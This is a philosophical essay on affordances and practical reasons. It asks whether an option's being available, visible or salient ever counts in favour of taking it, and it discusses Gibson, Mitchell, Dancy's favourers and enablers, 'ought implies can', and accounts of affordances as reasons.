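# Affordance and obligation: whether a visible option is ever a reason to act

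## What it means for an option to be available, visible, inviting or binding

An affordance is a possibility for action that an environment offers a particular agent, given that agent's abilities. A chair affords sitting to an adult, and a doorway affords passage to anyone who fits through it. The idea comes from the psychology of perception, but it raises the question in ethics and the theory of action of whether being able to do something, and knowing it, ever counts in favour of doing it. Being able to jump off a cliff gives nobody a reason to jump, but being able to rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond does seem to give a reason to act, and the difference is hard to explain. Designers of AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a task by choosing among available actions, face a similar question.

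In *Experiencing Mandates*, the philosopher Jonathan Mitchell (2021) describes a diner as the waiter wheels over the dessert trolley. Everything on it looks edible to him. Some of the desserts strike him as inviting, and then he sees the chocolate eclairs, which he feels he simply must eat. He reaches to grab them and the waiter rebukes him.

The eclairs were edible throughout the scene, which Mitchell uses to distinguish three grades in how a person can experience an option. A mere affordance, which he calls a "non-soliciting affordance", is an option that the agent experiences only as an opportunity. With a full stomach, the same diner would still see the desserts as things he could eat but feel no pull towards any of them. A soliciting affordance is an option that the agent experiences as inviting the action. An experienced mandate is one that the agent experiences as demanding the action,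 and that already moves him some way towards it. The term "experienced mandate" comes from Susanna Siegel's *Affordances and the Contents of Perception* (2014).

The border between inviting and demanding is the hard one to draw. Mitchell draws it with cases in which an invitation leaves someone cold. A man recovering from food poisoning walks down the confectionery aisle; the bright wrappers seem to call out to him, he is fond of sweet things, and he is unmoved. A vegetarian watches a brazen television advert for a beef burger and registers the invitation without the least inclination to accept it. Compare an office worker who is waiting for a grave telephone call when the telephone rings, or a recruit hearing an order from his drill instructor. Both feel moved to act, and both feel that the demand has authority over them. A demand can lack that authority, as when a petulant child insists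 on a toy and the parent feels no pull to give in. (Siegel and Mitchell disagree over the source of the feeling of having to answer: she puts it in what the agent perceives, he in the body's readiness to act.)

Some philosophers, including Hubert Dreyfus and Erik Rietveld, recognise only two grades, because they hold that a solicitation always readies the body for action. Mitchell replies that, if so, turning down any invitation should feel like restraint, as it does when someone holds back from the eclairs with their hand already on its way. Yet the convalescent in the supermarket seems to walk past the chocolate without effort. This argument relies on introspection, so a reader who does not recognise the supermarket case has little other reason to accept a middle grade, in which an option invites someone without readying their body to act.

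Whichever count is right, the grades describe experiences, and feeling that one has to act is a poor guide to whether one does have to. The diner does nothing wrong by leaving the eclairs on the trolley. But the parent may have promised the toy last week, and would then be obliged to buy it even if the child's shouting had little effect on anyone.

### Demand character and the postbox

Psychologists described objects as inviting or demanding action before the word "affordance" existed. In 1935 the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka wrote that "a fruit says 'Eat me'; water says 'Drink me'". He called this the demand character of things, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as a felt pull to action. Kurt Lewin's word for much the same thing was *Aufforderungscharakter*, which one translator rendered as "invitation character" and another as "valence". Lewin pictured valences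 as arrows that push a person towards an object or away from it.

Koffka thought that an object's pull on a person, its demand character, depended on the person's need. A postbox attracts someone who has a letter to post and leaves the same person indifferent on other days. He placed this pull in the behavioural environment, which is the world as it appears to one individual, rather than in the geographical environment, which everyone shares. He illustrated the distinction with a rider who crosses the frozen Lake of Constance believing it is a snow-covered plain, and who dies of shock on learning what he has ridden over.

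The American psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the noun "affordance" partly to reject this. There is only one postbox, he argued, and splitting it into a physical one and an experienced one is "pernicious". It gives anyone who writes letters and lives where there is a postal service the chance to post one, even when they have nothing to send. He was not surprised that people feel a special attraction to a postbox when they are carrying a letter. But he thought the affordance outlasts the attraction, so a theory of one could not serve as a theory of the other.

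An affordance in this sense still varies from agent to agent, because it depends on the agent's body and skills. A surface at knee height affords sitting, and knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. The affordance does not depend on whether the agent wants to sit or grasp anything.

Gibson also said that the environment affords things "for good or ill", which matters for any attempt to derive reasons from affordances. The brink of a cliff affords a walk along the top and a fall over the side. A knife affords cutting and being cut, and some plants afford nourishment while others afford poisoning. In Gibson's theory, people perceive value directly, seeing benefit and injury in things before they see shape and colour. But if that is right, the reason to eat a berry is that it will nourish, not merely that it can be eaten,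 since a poisonous berry can be eaten too.

By separating affordance from attraction, he left unexplained why a given person responds to so few of the affordances that exist regardless of need. Diners in a restaurant eat from their own plates, although the food at the next table affords eating just as well and may be more tempting. *The field and landscape of affordances* (Kiverstein, van Dijk and Rietveld, 2019) addresses this problem with a version of Koffka's two environments. The landscape of affordances is everything that a shared way of life makes available. The field of affordances is the much smaller part that draws a particular individual at a particular moment. Beefsteak is in the landscape for vegans and meat-eaters alike, but it enters the field only of someone who eats meat and has an appetite. Roy Dings, in *Understanding phenomenological differences in how affordances solicit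 action*, similarly argues that an affordance solicits action when it is relevant to the agent's concerns. If so, the pull of an option depends on the person who feels it as well as on the option, and a strong pull towards the eclairs may show only that the diner is hungry.

### Six claims about one option

"The option is there" can mean several things, and arguments about affordances often switch from one meaning to another. At least six claims need separating: that an option is available, that it is visible, that it is salient, that someone recommends it, that there is a reason to take it, and that it is obligatory.

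An option is available when the agent can take it now, whether or not she has noticed it. It is visible when she is also aware of it. In *The Mental Affordance Hypothesis*, Tom McClelland gives the example of a person who could climb a tree but hasn't noticed that she could. (He reserves the word "affordance" for opportunities that the agent can perceive and that ready her to act. The broader usage, which counts any possibility for action suited to the agent's abilities, makes it easier to ask what perceiving an affordance adds.) In a football example from Kiverstein and colleagues, the trainer on the sideline sees a gap between the defenders that the striker has missed, and shouts to him. Until the striker takes in the shout, the run through the gap is available to him but not visible.

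An available option is "visible", in the sense used here, when a person is aware of it, whether by sight or otherwise. Someone who knows there is a postbox round the corner is aware of the option of posting a letter, even though a wall hides the postbox. An illusory option does not qualify, because it is not available. James Gibson mentions the adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. Infants made the opposite error in the "visual cliff" experiments that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported in 1960. The experimenters extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop and tested infants who had begun to crawl. Many of the infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it. Crawling across was available, since the glass would have held them, but they saw a drop they would fall into.

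Salience is the degree to which an option draws attention compared with the others. The diner who cannot take his eyes off the eclairs knows that there is also a fruit salad, so the fruit salad is visible to him but hardly salient. A salient option need not be inviting or recommended. The red emergency handle in a railway carriage stands out more than anything else on the wall, but most passengers never feel drawn to pull it, and nobody recommends pulling it on an ordinary journey.

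An option can be recommended without there being a reason to take it. Suppose a colleague advises you to take the 8.40 train to be in time for a meeting, unaware that the organiser has cancelled the meeting. The advice perhaps gives you grounds for thinking that you have a reason to catch the train, but on the usual view that reasons are facts, the reason your colleague had in mind does not exist. A reason can also fall short of an obligation. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for someone who loves dancing to go, but he wrongs nobody by staying at home.

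The six claims are independent, so a later one can be true of an option when an earlier one is false. A tax return at the bottom of a drawer may be obligatory even if its owner has forgotten it exists. The safest way out of a burning building may be the one recommended on the wall notice, even if nobody can see it through the smoke. Inferring one claim from another is therefore an error in reasoning, even in the many cases where all six are true.

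### Reasons, permissions and requirements

The word "reason" needs similar care, because it can mean what counts in favour of an act, what the person has in mind when acting, or what explains the act. Suppose a woman in a long meeting takes a biscuit from a plate at her elbow. She has not eaten since breakfast and the meeting has two hours to go, which counts in favour of taking it. She is thinking, however, that the host baked the biscuits and would like to see them eaten. The plate's position also helps explain why she takes one, since she would not have done so if the plate had been at the far end of the table, but she never thinks about where it is.

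Her hunger is a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of the action whether or not it moves her. The host's feelings are her motivating reason, the consideration she acts on. The position of the plate is only an explanatory reason, since it helps explain what she did but was not a consideration she acted on. Older writing often treats "motivating" and "explanatory" as the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains why recent authors distinguish them.

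On one influential view, which the entry illustrates with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, these labels mark different questions one can ask about a fact, and the same fact may answer more than one. That a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity can be both a good reason for a finance minister to introduce it and her own reason for doing so. If she introduces it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, the good reason is not the one she acts on. The presence of an option can explain an action, as the plate does. It can also motivate one, as it would if the woman sincerely said she took the biscuit because "it was there". Neither fact settles whether the biscuit's being there was any reason to take it.

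Normative reasons are usually *pro tanto*, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone present. The humor is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment is a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the humor, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, either choice is permissible.

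"May" and "must" express further distinctions, about whether an action is permitted, optional or required. Suppose a library book is due back on Friday. Returning it on Tuesday is permitted, because doing so isn't wrong. It is also optional, because keeping the book until Thursday isn't wrong either. Returning it by Friday is required, and a borrower who fails to do so without an excuse is at fault. Every required action is permitted, so long as the requirements do not conflict, but none is optional.

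The borrower now walks past the library on Tuesday with the book in her bag and notices that the door is open. Stopping would save her a second trip, which is a good reason to go in and perhaps enough to make Tuesday the sensible day. The open door doesn't bring the deadline forward, because it has no authority over the terms of the loan. The library does have that authority, so it could bring the deadline forward by recalling the book early.

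### Two forms of the question

Was the open door itself a reason for the borrower to act, or did it only let her act on a reason she already had? The same question arises for any visible option, and it has two forms that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether the visibility of an option itself counts in favour of taking it. On John Broome's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reason is a consideration that plays the "for" role when we explain what someone ought to do by weighing considerations for and against it. On this account, visibility counts in favour of acting only if "I can see that I could" belongs on the "for" side, next to "I am hungry" and "it would save a trip". McClelland imagines a field full of footballs, in which a player is likely to respond to one that is particularly well placed. If awareness of an option were always a reason to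 take it, a player who knows that he could kick any of the balls would have as many reasons to kick as there are balls. One could reply that these reasons are extremely weak, or that only options which solicit action supply them. Anyone who gives the second reply has to explain why a pull that varies with appetite should count in favour of the option.

The other form of the question is whether visibility can be evidence that something else counts in favour of acting, or can help make something else count in favour of it. A berry's colour can indicate that it is ripe, but the colour is only evidence of the berry's food value, which is the reason to eat it. Such evidence can mislead. Gibson observes that people often misperceive the food value of substances, and that an innocent-looking leaf may be a nettle.

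Helping to make it the case is different again. Suppose that a run through the gap would have led the striker's team to a goal. That was true before he noticed the gap, and noticing it gave the run no further advantage. Yet it seems harsh to say that he ought to have made a run he had no idea was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a starker case from Judith Thomson, in which flipping a light switch at home will, by a freak coincidence nobody could foresee, badly burn the neighbour. The burn seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, but many people find it hard to accept that one ought not to flip it. Perspectivists conclude that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if it falls within that person's epistemic perspective, for instance because she knows it or is in a position to know it. Others say that there are two verdicts, one relative to all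 the facts and one relative to what the agent knows.

On either view, the striker's awareness of the gap could matter a great deal without being a reason to run. Someone can consistently hold that seeing the gap is no reason to run into it and that, relative to what he knew, the striker was not required to run before he saw it.

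## The view that availability is a condition for having a reason, not a reason

On one influential view, the library's open door made it possible for the borrower to return her book on Tuesday but was not itself a reason to return it. Her reason for stopping was that it would save her a second trip. The open door was a condition for having that reason, because stopping at a locked library would not have saved her that trip. Jonathan Dancy supplied the vocabulary for this view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He uses "favourer" for a consideration that counts in favour of an action, and "enabler" for a condition that does not itself count in favour of the action but allows another consideration to do so.

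### Favourers and enablers

Dancy's main example is a promise. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, lays the example out as an argument, which runs like this if the promise is Sue's and she has promised to rake the leaves:

1. Sue promised to rake the leaves.
2. Nobody forced the promise out of her.
3. She is able to rake them.
4. She has no greater reason not to rake them.
5. So she ought to rake them.

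Only Sue's promise favours raking the leaves. Dancy thinks she would have no reason to keep the promise if someone had forced it out of her, so the absence of duress matters. But it would be odd for her to rake because nobody had threatened her. Similarly, the promise would give her no reason to rake if she were unable to, yet her ability to rake does not itself favour raking. The absence of a greater reason to do something else has a different role. If a sick child gave Sue more reason to stay indoors, the promise would still give her some reason to rake, but it would no longer determine what she ought to do.

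The difference between disabling a reason and outweighing it is easiest to see with reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes someone who sees something that looks red, which is normally some reason to believe that it is red. But he also believes that he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red look is now a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and no reason to believe that it is red. Likewise, if Sue becomes paralysed, Dancy would say that her promise no longer favours raking, not that it still favours raking but is outweighed.

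In an interview with Richard Marshall, Dancy compared enablers to a theatre's backstage staff, who make the actors' performance possible but do not appear in the play. Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, gives the example of a match that lit because it was struck. It would not have lit if it had been wet, but its dryness only enabled the striking to light it.

Dancy also recognises intensifiers, which strengthen a reason, and attenuators, which weaken one. Suppose a woman is in trouble and a passer-by is the only other person around. Her trouble is a reason for him to help, and his being the only one there intensifies that reason without being a separate reason. If the trouble is her own fault, that may attenuate the reason. So a fact about who is in a position to act can affect how strong a reason is even if it is never a reason itself.

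### "Ought implies can" and its converse

If ability enables every obligation, then nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. This is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Write O(φ) for "the agent ought to φ" and C(φ) for "the agent can φ", where φ stands for any action. The principle and its converse are then:

- "Ought" implies "can": O(φ) → C(φ)
- "Can" implies "ought": C(φ) → O(φ)

A man walking home past a row of parked cars could let down all their tyres, but it is not the case that he ought to, so "can" does not imply "ought". His case is consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which only rules out cases in which someone ought to do what he can't. The principle also holds for what he ought to do, which is to leave the cars alone, because he can do that.

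The converse also conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which is a worse problem. The man can let down the tyres and he can refrain, so by the converse he ought to do each. If it follows that he ought to do both, the principle entails that he can do both at once, which is impossible. Some philosophers who believe in moral dilemmas reject the step from "each" to "both", but the tyre example refutes the converse even without that step.

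A defender of affordances as reasons needs only the weaker claim that being able to do something is always *some* reason to do it. The tyre example doesn't easily refute this claim, because a weak reason might exist but be outweighed by the owners' interests. Väyrynen argues that there isn't even a weak reason, since the fact that a person can do something heinous doesn't count at all in favour of doing it. An opponent may answer that very weak reasons often sound like no reason at all, because mentioning a reason suggests that it deserves attention.

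Dancy has a second argument, which Väyrynen also endorses. Ability is a general enabler, meaning that it enables every reason to act. If it were also a reason, everything people ought to do would have one reason in common. Someone who learned only that Sue ought to be at the town hall by six would then already know one reason why, namely that she can be there. But he does not seem to know any.

These arguments assume that reasons depend on ability, which not everyone accepts. Streumer (2018), in *I Ought to Reply, So I Can*, defends the claim that there can be a reason for a person to do something only if she can do it. The claim that there is a reason for Jane, an ordinary human being, to travel back in time and prevent slavery seems false, and the obvious explanation is that she can't. A narrower explanation, that there are no reasons to do things that require time travel, would not rule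 out other absurd claims, such as that Jane has a reason to reach the other side of the world within thirty seconds to prevent a plane crash. Each new restriction would need another, and all the cases they would have to cover are things Jane is unable to do.

Streumer also argues from deliberation. Slavery caused so much suffering that a reason to go back in time and prevent it would outweigh almost any other. If Jane had such a reason, then whenever she thought about how to spend an afternoon, she would have to conclude that she should try to travel through time. A third argument is that there are no reasons for a table to do anything, and someone who cannot perform an action is in the same position with regard to that action as a table is with regard to all actions.

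Paul Henne and colleagues accept that Jane has a reason to travel back in time and prevent slavery even though she can't, a conclusion Streumer finds absurd. They point out that if she somehow did it, nobody would say she had acted without a reason. Streumer replies that this shows only that she would have a reason if she became able to go.

The same critics have survey evidence about "ought". In one story, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away, and then decides to stay at home until 11.45. Sixty per cent of participants judged that he ought to keep his promise, even though they knew he no longer could. The figure was 80 per cent when Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri used a story in which a car accident prevents the meeting, but in a similar story from Henne's group 68 per cent denied that the promise still bound the driver. Streumer answers that "ought"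 and "can" both need dates. On this view, after 11.30 Adams no longer ought to be at the restaurant at noon, but he ought not to have made himself unable to get there. When other researchers offered participants answers that distinguished the times, their responses fitted the principle. The wording seems to have affected the results a good deal, so the surveys are weak evidence for either side.

Ulrike Heuer argues from cases like Adams's, in which people disable themselves, that reasons do not require ability either. If she is right, availability isn't even a condition for having a reason. That would be a problem for Dancy's account of promises, but it would not show that availability favours anything.

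### The argument from excess

McClelland's example of a field of footballs raised the worry that people would have far too many reasons if availability were always a reason. Some arithmetic shows why replying that these reasons are extremely weak does not help.

Suppose soup, pie and salad are worth 5, 4 and 1 to a diner once he has taken everything of value into account (taste, price, health), and ordering nothing is worth 0. Now suppose we add a bonus of 2 to each option because it is available, or bonuses for salience because the menu has a red border around the pie and prints the salad in bold.

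| Option | Worth | With availability bonus | With salience bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Pie | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Salad | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordering nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the same availability bonus to every option leaves their order unchanged, whatever the size of the bonus. The soup still beats the pie by one, so the diner can ignore the bonus if he is looking for the best option. Streumer says of reasons to do the impossible that a consideration that cannot affect the result of rational deliberation does not seem to be a reason at all. The same principle counts against a reason that every option shares equally.

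Ordering nothing is also an available option, though it is easy to overlook because it does not look like one of the items on offer. Suppose the kitchen also has a stew that will disagree with the diner, worth −1. If only dishes received the availability bonus, the stew would rise to 1 and beat ordering nothing, at 0. But ordering nothing receives the bonus too, so it beats the stew by 2 to 1. Availability therefore does not favour doing something over doing nothing.

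The salience bonuses, however, raise the pie from 4 to 6 and put it ahead of the soup, although it tastes no better and costs no less than before. If the restaurant reprinted the menu with the border round the soup, the soup would come first again. Anyone who counts salience as a reason has to accept that changing the menu's design can change what the diner has most reason to eat. The border may mean something, for example that the pie is the dish the cook does best. But then the diner's reason is the quality of the cooking, which belonged in the pie's original score, so counting the border as well would count that quality twice.

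So an equal bonus for every option doesn't affect the choice, while a bonus that varies with salience can change it without any difference in value to justify the change. This argument assumes that the diner picks whatever has the highest total. If he chose among the three dishes at random, in proportion to their totals, he would order the salad one time in ten without the availability bonus and nearly one time in five with it. The bonus can therefore do harm, but that hardly suggests he has been ignoring a reason. The argument also assumes that reasons add up like numbers. Dancy told Marshall that there is no unit of measurement for reasons, and that people estimate their strength instead of measuring it. Finally, the argument doesn't rule out the view that only *some* affordances are reasons, namely those whose pull follows real differences in value.

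### "Because it's there"

People sometimes give availability as their reason for acting. According to a well-known story, somebody asked the British mountaineer George Mallory why he wanted to climb Mount Everest, and he replied, "Because it's there." Taken literally, his answer gives the mountain's existence as a reason to climb it. On Dancy's view, the mountain's existence is only a condition for having a reason to climb it, since nobody can climb a mountain that doesn't exist.

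Mallory's reply is better read as a hint at reasons he did not state. If Everest's being there were itself the reason, he would have had just as much reason to climb the stairs of his hotel. But Everest is also the highest mountain in the world, climbing it was extremely hard, and at the time nobody was known to have reached the top. To find out which of these mattered to him, one could imagine changing them one at a time while leaving the mountain where it is. If a cable car to the summit would have put him off, the difficulty mattered to him. The novelty mattered if he would have lost interest after a hundred people had climbed it the year before.

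A defender of the literal interpretation can use Dancy's own distinction against this test. Perhaps the mountain's being there is the favourer, and its being unclimbed is only the enabler that lets its being there count as a reason. Imagining changes cannot rule this out, because removing either an enabler or a favourer destroys the reason. (A Harvard seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), makes a related complaint, that Dancy should not define enablers by what would happen without them.) To decide which is which, one has to ask what would be good about the climb. "Nobody has ever done it" at least begins to answer that question, but "it's there" does not.

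Mallory may also have meant that he didn't need a reason. A man humming in the bath can say "no reason" when asked why, and there is nothing wrong with his humming. An expedition that risks the lives of climbers and porters is harder to defend this way, because the risk is a reason not to go and has to be weighed against a reason to go. But if this is what Mallory meant, he was not giving the mountain's presence as a reason, even if he was entitled to dismiss the question.

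"Because I can" does not usually give a reason for acting. A landlord who says it when a tenant asks why he is raising the rent usually means that nobody can stop him. The absence of that obstacle doesn't count in favour of raising the rent. Väyrynen takes a real exception from Dancy. When someone who has been paralysed for a while finds that she can flex her arm again, the fact that she can may be a reason for her to flex it.

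One could say that her reason is really the pleasure of moving again, or the chance to find out how far she has recovered. Dancy does not need to say so, since he thinks a consideration can play different roles in different cases. Her recent paralysis could let her ability count in favour of moving, though a year later the same ability will be no reason to flex anything. The exception does rule out the claim that ability is *never* a reason, so Väyrynen says only that it normally isn't one.

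### Objections to the distinction

Vorobej thinks that Dancy has more categories than he needs. Dancy says that in the absence of Sue's ability, her promise would give her no reason to act. Vorobej points out that deleting "she is able to" from the argument leaves the promise as good a reason as before, so Dancy must mean that the promise would give no reason if that premise were false. He argues that a simpler relation, which he calls supplementation, can explain this. One premise supplements another if it is irrelevant to the conclusion by itself, the other is relevant by itself, and the two together support the conclusion more strongly than the other does alone. Sue's ability supplements her promise because it rules out one way the case for raking could fail. Intensifiers supplement favourers too, so Vorobej replaces Dancy's four categories with two relations, favouring and supplementing.

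This simplification doesn't threaten the view that availability isn't a reason, since Vorobej's analysis makes ability irrelevant by itself. But it lets "stronger support" cover two different changes. When the passer-by learns that he is the only person around, his reason to help becomes stronger. When the neighbour learns that Sue is fit enough to rake, he becomes more confident that she ought to, but her promise gives her no stronger reason to do so than before.

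A more serious objection denies that the promise is the whole reason. According to the Harvard handout, critics can say that Dancy has described only part of what grounds the reason, and that the full ground is that Sue *freely* promised. Joseph Raz similarly holds that enablers are parts of complete reasons. By the same logic, Sue's complete reason might be that she freely promised to do something she can do, which would make her ability part of the reason and not only a condition for having it. A similar objection can be made to the match example, since John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produce it, which would include the match's dryness.

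Dancy has replied that once enablers are included in the reason, there is no natural place to stop, because enablers may need enablers of their own. The reason could grow to include nearly everything about the situation, and would then be useless to anyone deliberating. The handout answers that it is difficult to think of more than three or four candidates in any of Dancy's cases. That seems a fair answer, and it leaves the choice between Dancy and Raz open. But the question about availability does not depend on that choice. Part of a complete reason need not count in favour of anything by itself, just as one key cannot open a safe-deposit box that needs two. Whether Sue's ability is part of her reason or a condition on it, someone who can rake the leaves has no reason to do so if there is nothing else to be said for raking them.

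Väyrynen asks what enablers contribute to an explanation of what someone ought to do. He tests Bradford Skow's theory, on which a complete answer to a why-question lists all the reasons why something is so and nothing else. Sue's ability to rake is not among the reasons why she ought to rake. On Skow's theory, it might still be a higher-level reason, a reason why her promise is a reason. Väyrynen doubts this too. A good candidate for a higher-level reason is the fact that promising creates a legitimate expectation, because this helps to make promises binding. Sue's ability is only a background condition for such facts to make her promise a reason, and the fact that she would lose the reason if she were unable to rake does not show that her ability creates it.

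Väyrynen also points out that, on Skow's main theory, every reason why something is so is either a cause or a ground of it, and that neither relation runs both ways. Enabling can, as in Shlomit Cohen's example of two footballers, Bale and Ronaldo, each of whom is able to be a good forward because the other is. Yet Sue's ability seems to belong in a full account of why her promise counts. If a neighbour asks why promising means that she ought to rake, "well, nothing is stopping her" can be a sensible reply. Väyrynen concludes that a fact may be part of an explanation without being a reason at any level, though he leaves open whether enablers are part of the answer or are taken for granted in the question. Either view would explain how people can properly mention availability when they explain a duty, without offering it as a reason for the duty.

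*What is a reason to act?* (Setiya, 2013) gives an account of reasons that also challenges the distinction. On this account, a fact is a normative reason for someone to act if it is a premise of sound reasoning towards being motivated to do so, and the other premises of that reasoning are available to her. Suppose Sue reasons, "I promised to rake the leaves, and I can, so I will." The reasoning looks sound, and "I can" looks like one of its premises. Unless something disqualifies that premise, the account appears to make her ability a reason.

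Dancy would reject the assumption that everything relevant to a piece of reasoning is a premise of it. In an example he gave Marshall, the police find a gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think him guilty. The gun doesn't look planted. That isn't further evidence against the butler, but if the gun had looked planted, finding it there would have been a reason to think him innocent. Sue's "I can" could work in the same way, as a check that her promise still counts. Ordinary reasoning supports Dancy, since "I promised, so I'll rake the leaves" seems complete without any mention of ability, while "I can rake the leaves, so I will" seems to be missing its reason. A defender of the premise account could accept this and require each reason to be a premise that recommends the action, but the account would then rely on the idea of favouring, which it was supposed to explain.

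### Whether awareness is a condition too

*The Reasoning View* traces accounts like Setiya's to the thought that a normative reason must be something that could also be the agent's motivating reason. If a reason must be something a person can act on, and nobody can act on a fact she is unaware of, then awareness might be a second general enabler, a condition for having a reason just as ability is.

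In *Reasons and Guidance*, Way and Whiting call the underlying thesis the response constraint. Under this constraint, a fact is a reason for you to do something only if you can do it *for that reason*. This is stronger than saying that reasons require ability, since someone who can go home may be unable to act on a particular reason for going. Some philosophers add that acting for a reason requires knowing the relevant fact, and conclude that unknown facts are not reasons. This is one argument for perspectivism, the view on which the striker's ignorance of the gap mattered to what he ought to do.

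Philosophers disagree about how much awareness a person needs to act for a reason. Dancy told Marshall that belief is enough. He imagines running for a bus because he believes, from his memory of the timetable, that it is about to leave. He has misremembered the timetable, but the times have since changed, so his belief happens to be true. Dancy says his reason for running is that the bus is about to leave. John Hyman and Jennifer Hornsby say this cannot be his reason, because he doesn't know that the bus is about to leave.

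The response constraint faces a well-known counterexample. Beth's friends have organised a surprise party at her house, and she loves surprise parties. That seems to be a reason for her to go home. But she cannot go home for that reason, because if she knew about the party there would be no surprise. Some philosophers conclude that the party is no reason for her to go. Way and Whiting object that a friend could tell her, apparently truthfully, that there is a reason to go home but he can't say what it is.

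Way and Whiting solve this by distinguishing two kinds of ability. Without a racket, the tennis player Andy Murray still has the general ability to serve, but he lacks the specific ability to serve here and now. Way and Whiting argue that a reason requires only a general ability to respond to reasons of that kind. Beth has this ability, since she can go somewhere because something she will enjoy is there. Elliot has it too. He has never heard of iron, but he can eat things because they are good for him, so the iron in spinach seems to be a reason for him to eat it. Way and Whiting accept that the constraint, read this way, no longer supports the argument for perspectivism. Setiya also says that a person may be unaware of a normative reason, though he requires the rest of the reasoning to be available to her.

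Beth and Elliot are unaware of the fact that favours acting, but someone can also be unaware of the option. A woman on a pier sees a swimmer in difficulty but has not noticed the lifebelt behind a sign. A man nearby has noticed the lifebelt but not the swimmer. Neither can throw the lifebelt in order to save the swimmer until they learn what the other knows. If having a reason requires the specific ability to act on it, neither yet has a reason to throw the lifebelt. If a general ability is enough, both already do. The second view seems more natural, because someone who shouts "Behind the sign!" is telling the woman how to do something she already has a reason to do. Even if the specific ability is required, seeing the lifebelt would only allow the swimmer's danger to count in favour of throwing it, and would not make the danger a stronger reason.

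Ignorance can sometimes take away an ability. A woman who does not know the combination of a safe can physically turn the dial to the right numbers, but in the ordinary sense she can't open it. If reasons require ability in that sense, she has no reason to open the safe now, even if it holds medicine her son needs. In such cases awareness is a condition for having a reason only because it is a condition for being able to act. The woman on the pier is different because she could discover her option by glancing behind the sign.

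Making awareness a condition for every reason would also let people avoid having reasons by not looking. Suppose a landlord receives a letter warning that a boiler in one of his flats is leaking gas, recognises the inspector's envelope and leaves it unopened. If he has no reason to repair a boiler he doesn't know is faulty, he has avoided having one by not reading his post. Perspectivists can reply that being in a position to know about the leak is enough to give him a reason to repair the boiler, or that he had a strong reason to open the letter. The first reply works only when the information is easy to get. On the second, he still did something wrong, but he had reason only to open the letter, whereas his tenants would say he had reason to repair the boiler.

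## The view that some affordances are reasons or moral demands

On Dancy's account, an affordance usually only allows other facts to count as reasons. Some philosophers give affordances a larger role. Starzak and Schlicht (2023) argue in *Can affordances be reasons?* that an affordance can itself be a reason to act. Fabienne Peter (2024) proposes that when a situation seems to demand something of people, they are experiencing certain affordances, which she calls moral affordances. Neither claim entails that being able to do something is always a reason to do it.

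### Affordances as facts

Starzak and Schlicht begin from the view that reasons are facts. The main rival view, which they associate with Donald Davidson, is that the reasons that motivate and explain actions are mental states. On Davidson's view, a woman's reason for walking to the fridge is her desire for a drink together with her belief that there is one in the fridge. If reasons are facts, her reason is that there is a drink in the fridge.

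On the second view, a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks to reduce child obesity can act on the same fact that justifies the tax. If justifying reasons were facts but motivating reasons were mental states, she could never act on that fact. Hans-Johann Glock calls that conclusion absurd.

An affordance can be a reason in this sense only if it is a fact. Starzak and Schlicht argue that it can be, on one common account where a fact consists in something having a property. A cup is graspable by someone with hands of the right size. The size of her hands is as objective as the width of the cup, so the cup's being graspable by her is a fact, whether or not she has noticed it. They concede that the argument may fail on other accounts of facts or affordances.

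Affordances and reasons both differ from one agent to another. A man's illness is a reason for his friend Adam to visit him, but not for Bertha, who doesn't know him. This similarity makes affordances look like the right kind of fact to be reasons. It can't show that they are reasons, because many facts about a particular person and her surroundings give her no reason to do anything. For example, the fact that Adam is taller than his friend's bookcase usually gives him no reason to act.

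Starzak and Schlicht also say that the possibility of skiing in Austria is a reason for people who enjoy skiing to go there. This is a convincing example of an affordance that counts in favour of an action, but the action is travelling to Austria rather than skiing. A skier already at the top of the slope has a reason to set off because she will enjoy it, not just because she can. An affordance can therefore be a reason to put oneself in a position to use it, at least when using it would be worthwhile. Likewise, the drink in the fridge is a reason to walk to the fridge. Neither example supports the claim that an option is itself a reason to take it.

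### The selection problem

An affordance might explain an action without justifying it. Starzak and Schlicht think such explanations work best for very simple creatures. A bacterium can do few things in its surroundings, and natural selection has largely fixed how it responds. In the simplest case there is one affordance and one response, and we don't need to suppose that the bacterium appreciates any reason for responding.

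A situation affords many actions, so an affordance alone can't explain why an agent took one of them. Suppose a man at his desk drinks from a glass of water. The glass afforded drinking, but he could also have watered the plant with it, thrown it at the wall or left it where it was. "Because he could" would have been just as true of any of these. Starzak and Schlicht call for an account of affordance selection to deal with this problem.

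An obvious answer is that the man was thirsty, so the glass solicited drinking and not throwing. Starzak and Schlicht accept that affordances differ in this way, but they think this answer makes the agent seem passive and neglects what he has to know. In the United States, for example, a mailbox and a litter bin afford roughly the same physical movements, so a person with a letter has to know something about the postal service to put it in the right one.

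Starzak and Schlicht conclude that an affordance is a person's motivating reason only if she relates to it in the right way. Many philosophers would require her to endorse it explicitly, recognising it as her reason and seeing that it favours the action. But a professional footballer who dribbles to the left of a defender acts for a reason without doing this. Starzak and Schlicht adopt a weaker requirement from Arruda and Povinelli. The player's trained dispositions must be his own, and he must be able to connect his move with a reason, even if he does not actually do so. They add that learning is a good sign of acting for one's own reasons, because a creature that repeats what went well and changes what went badly seems to evaluate its actions from its own perspective.

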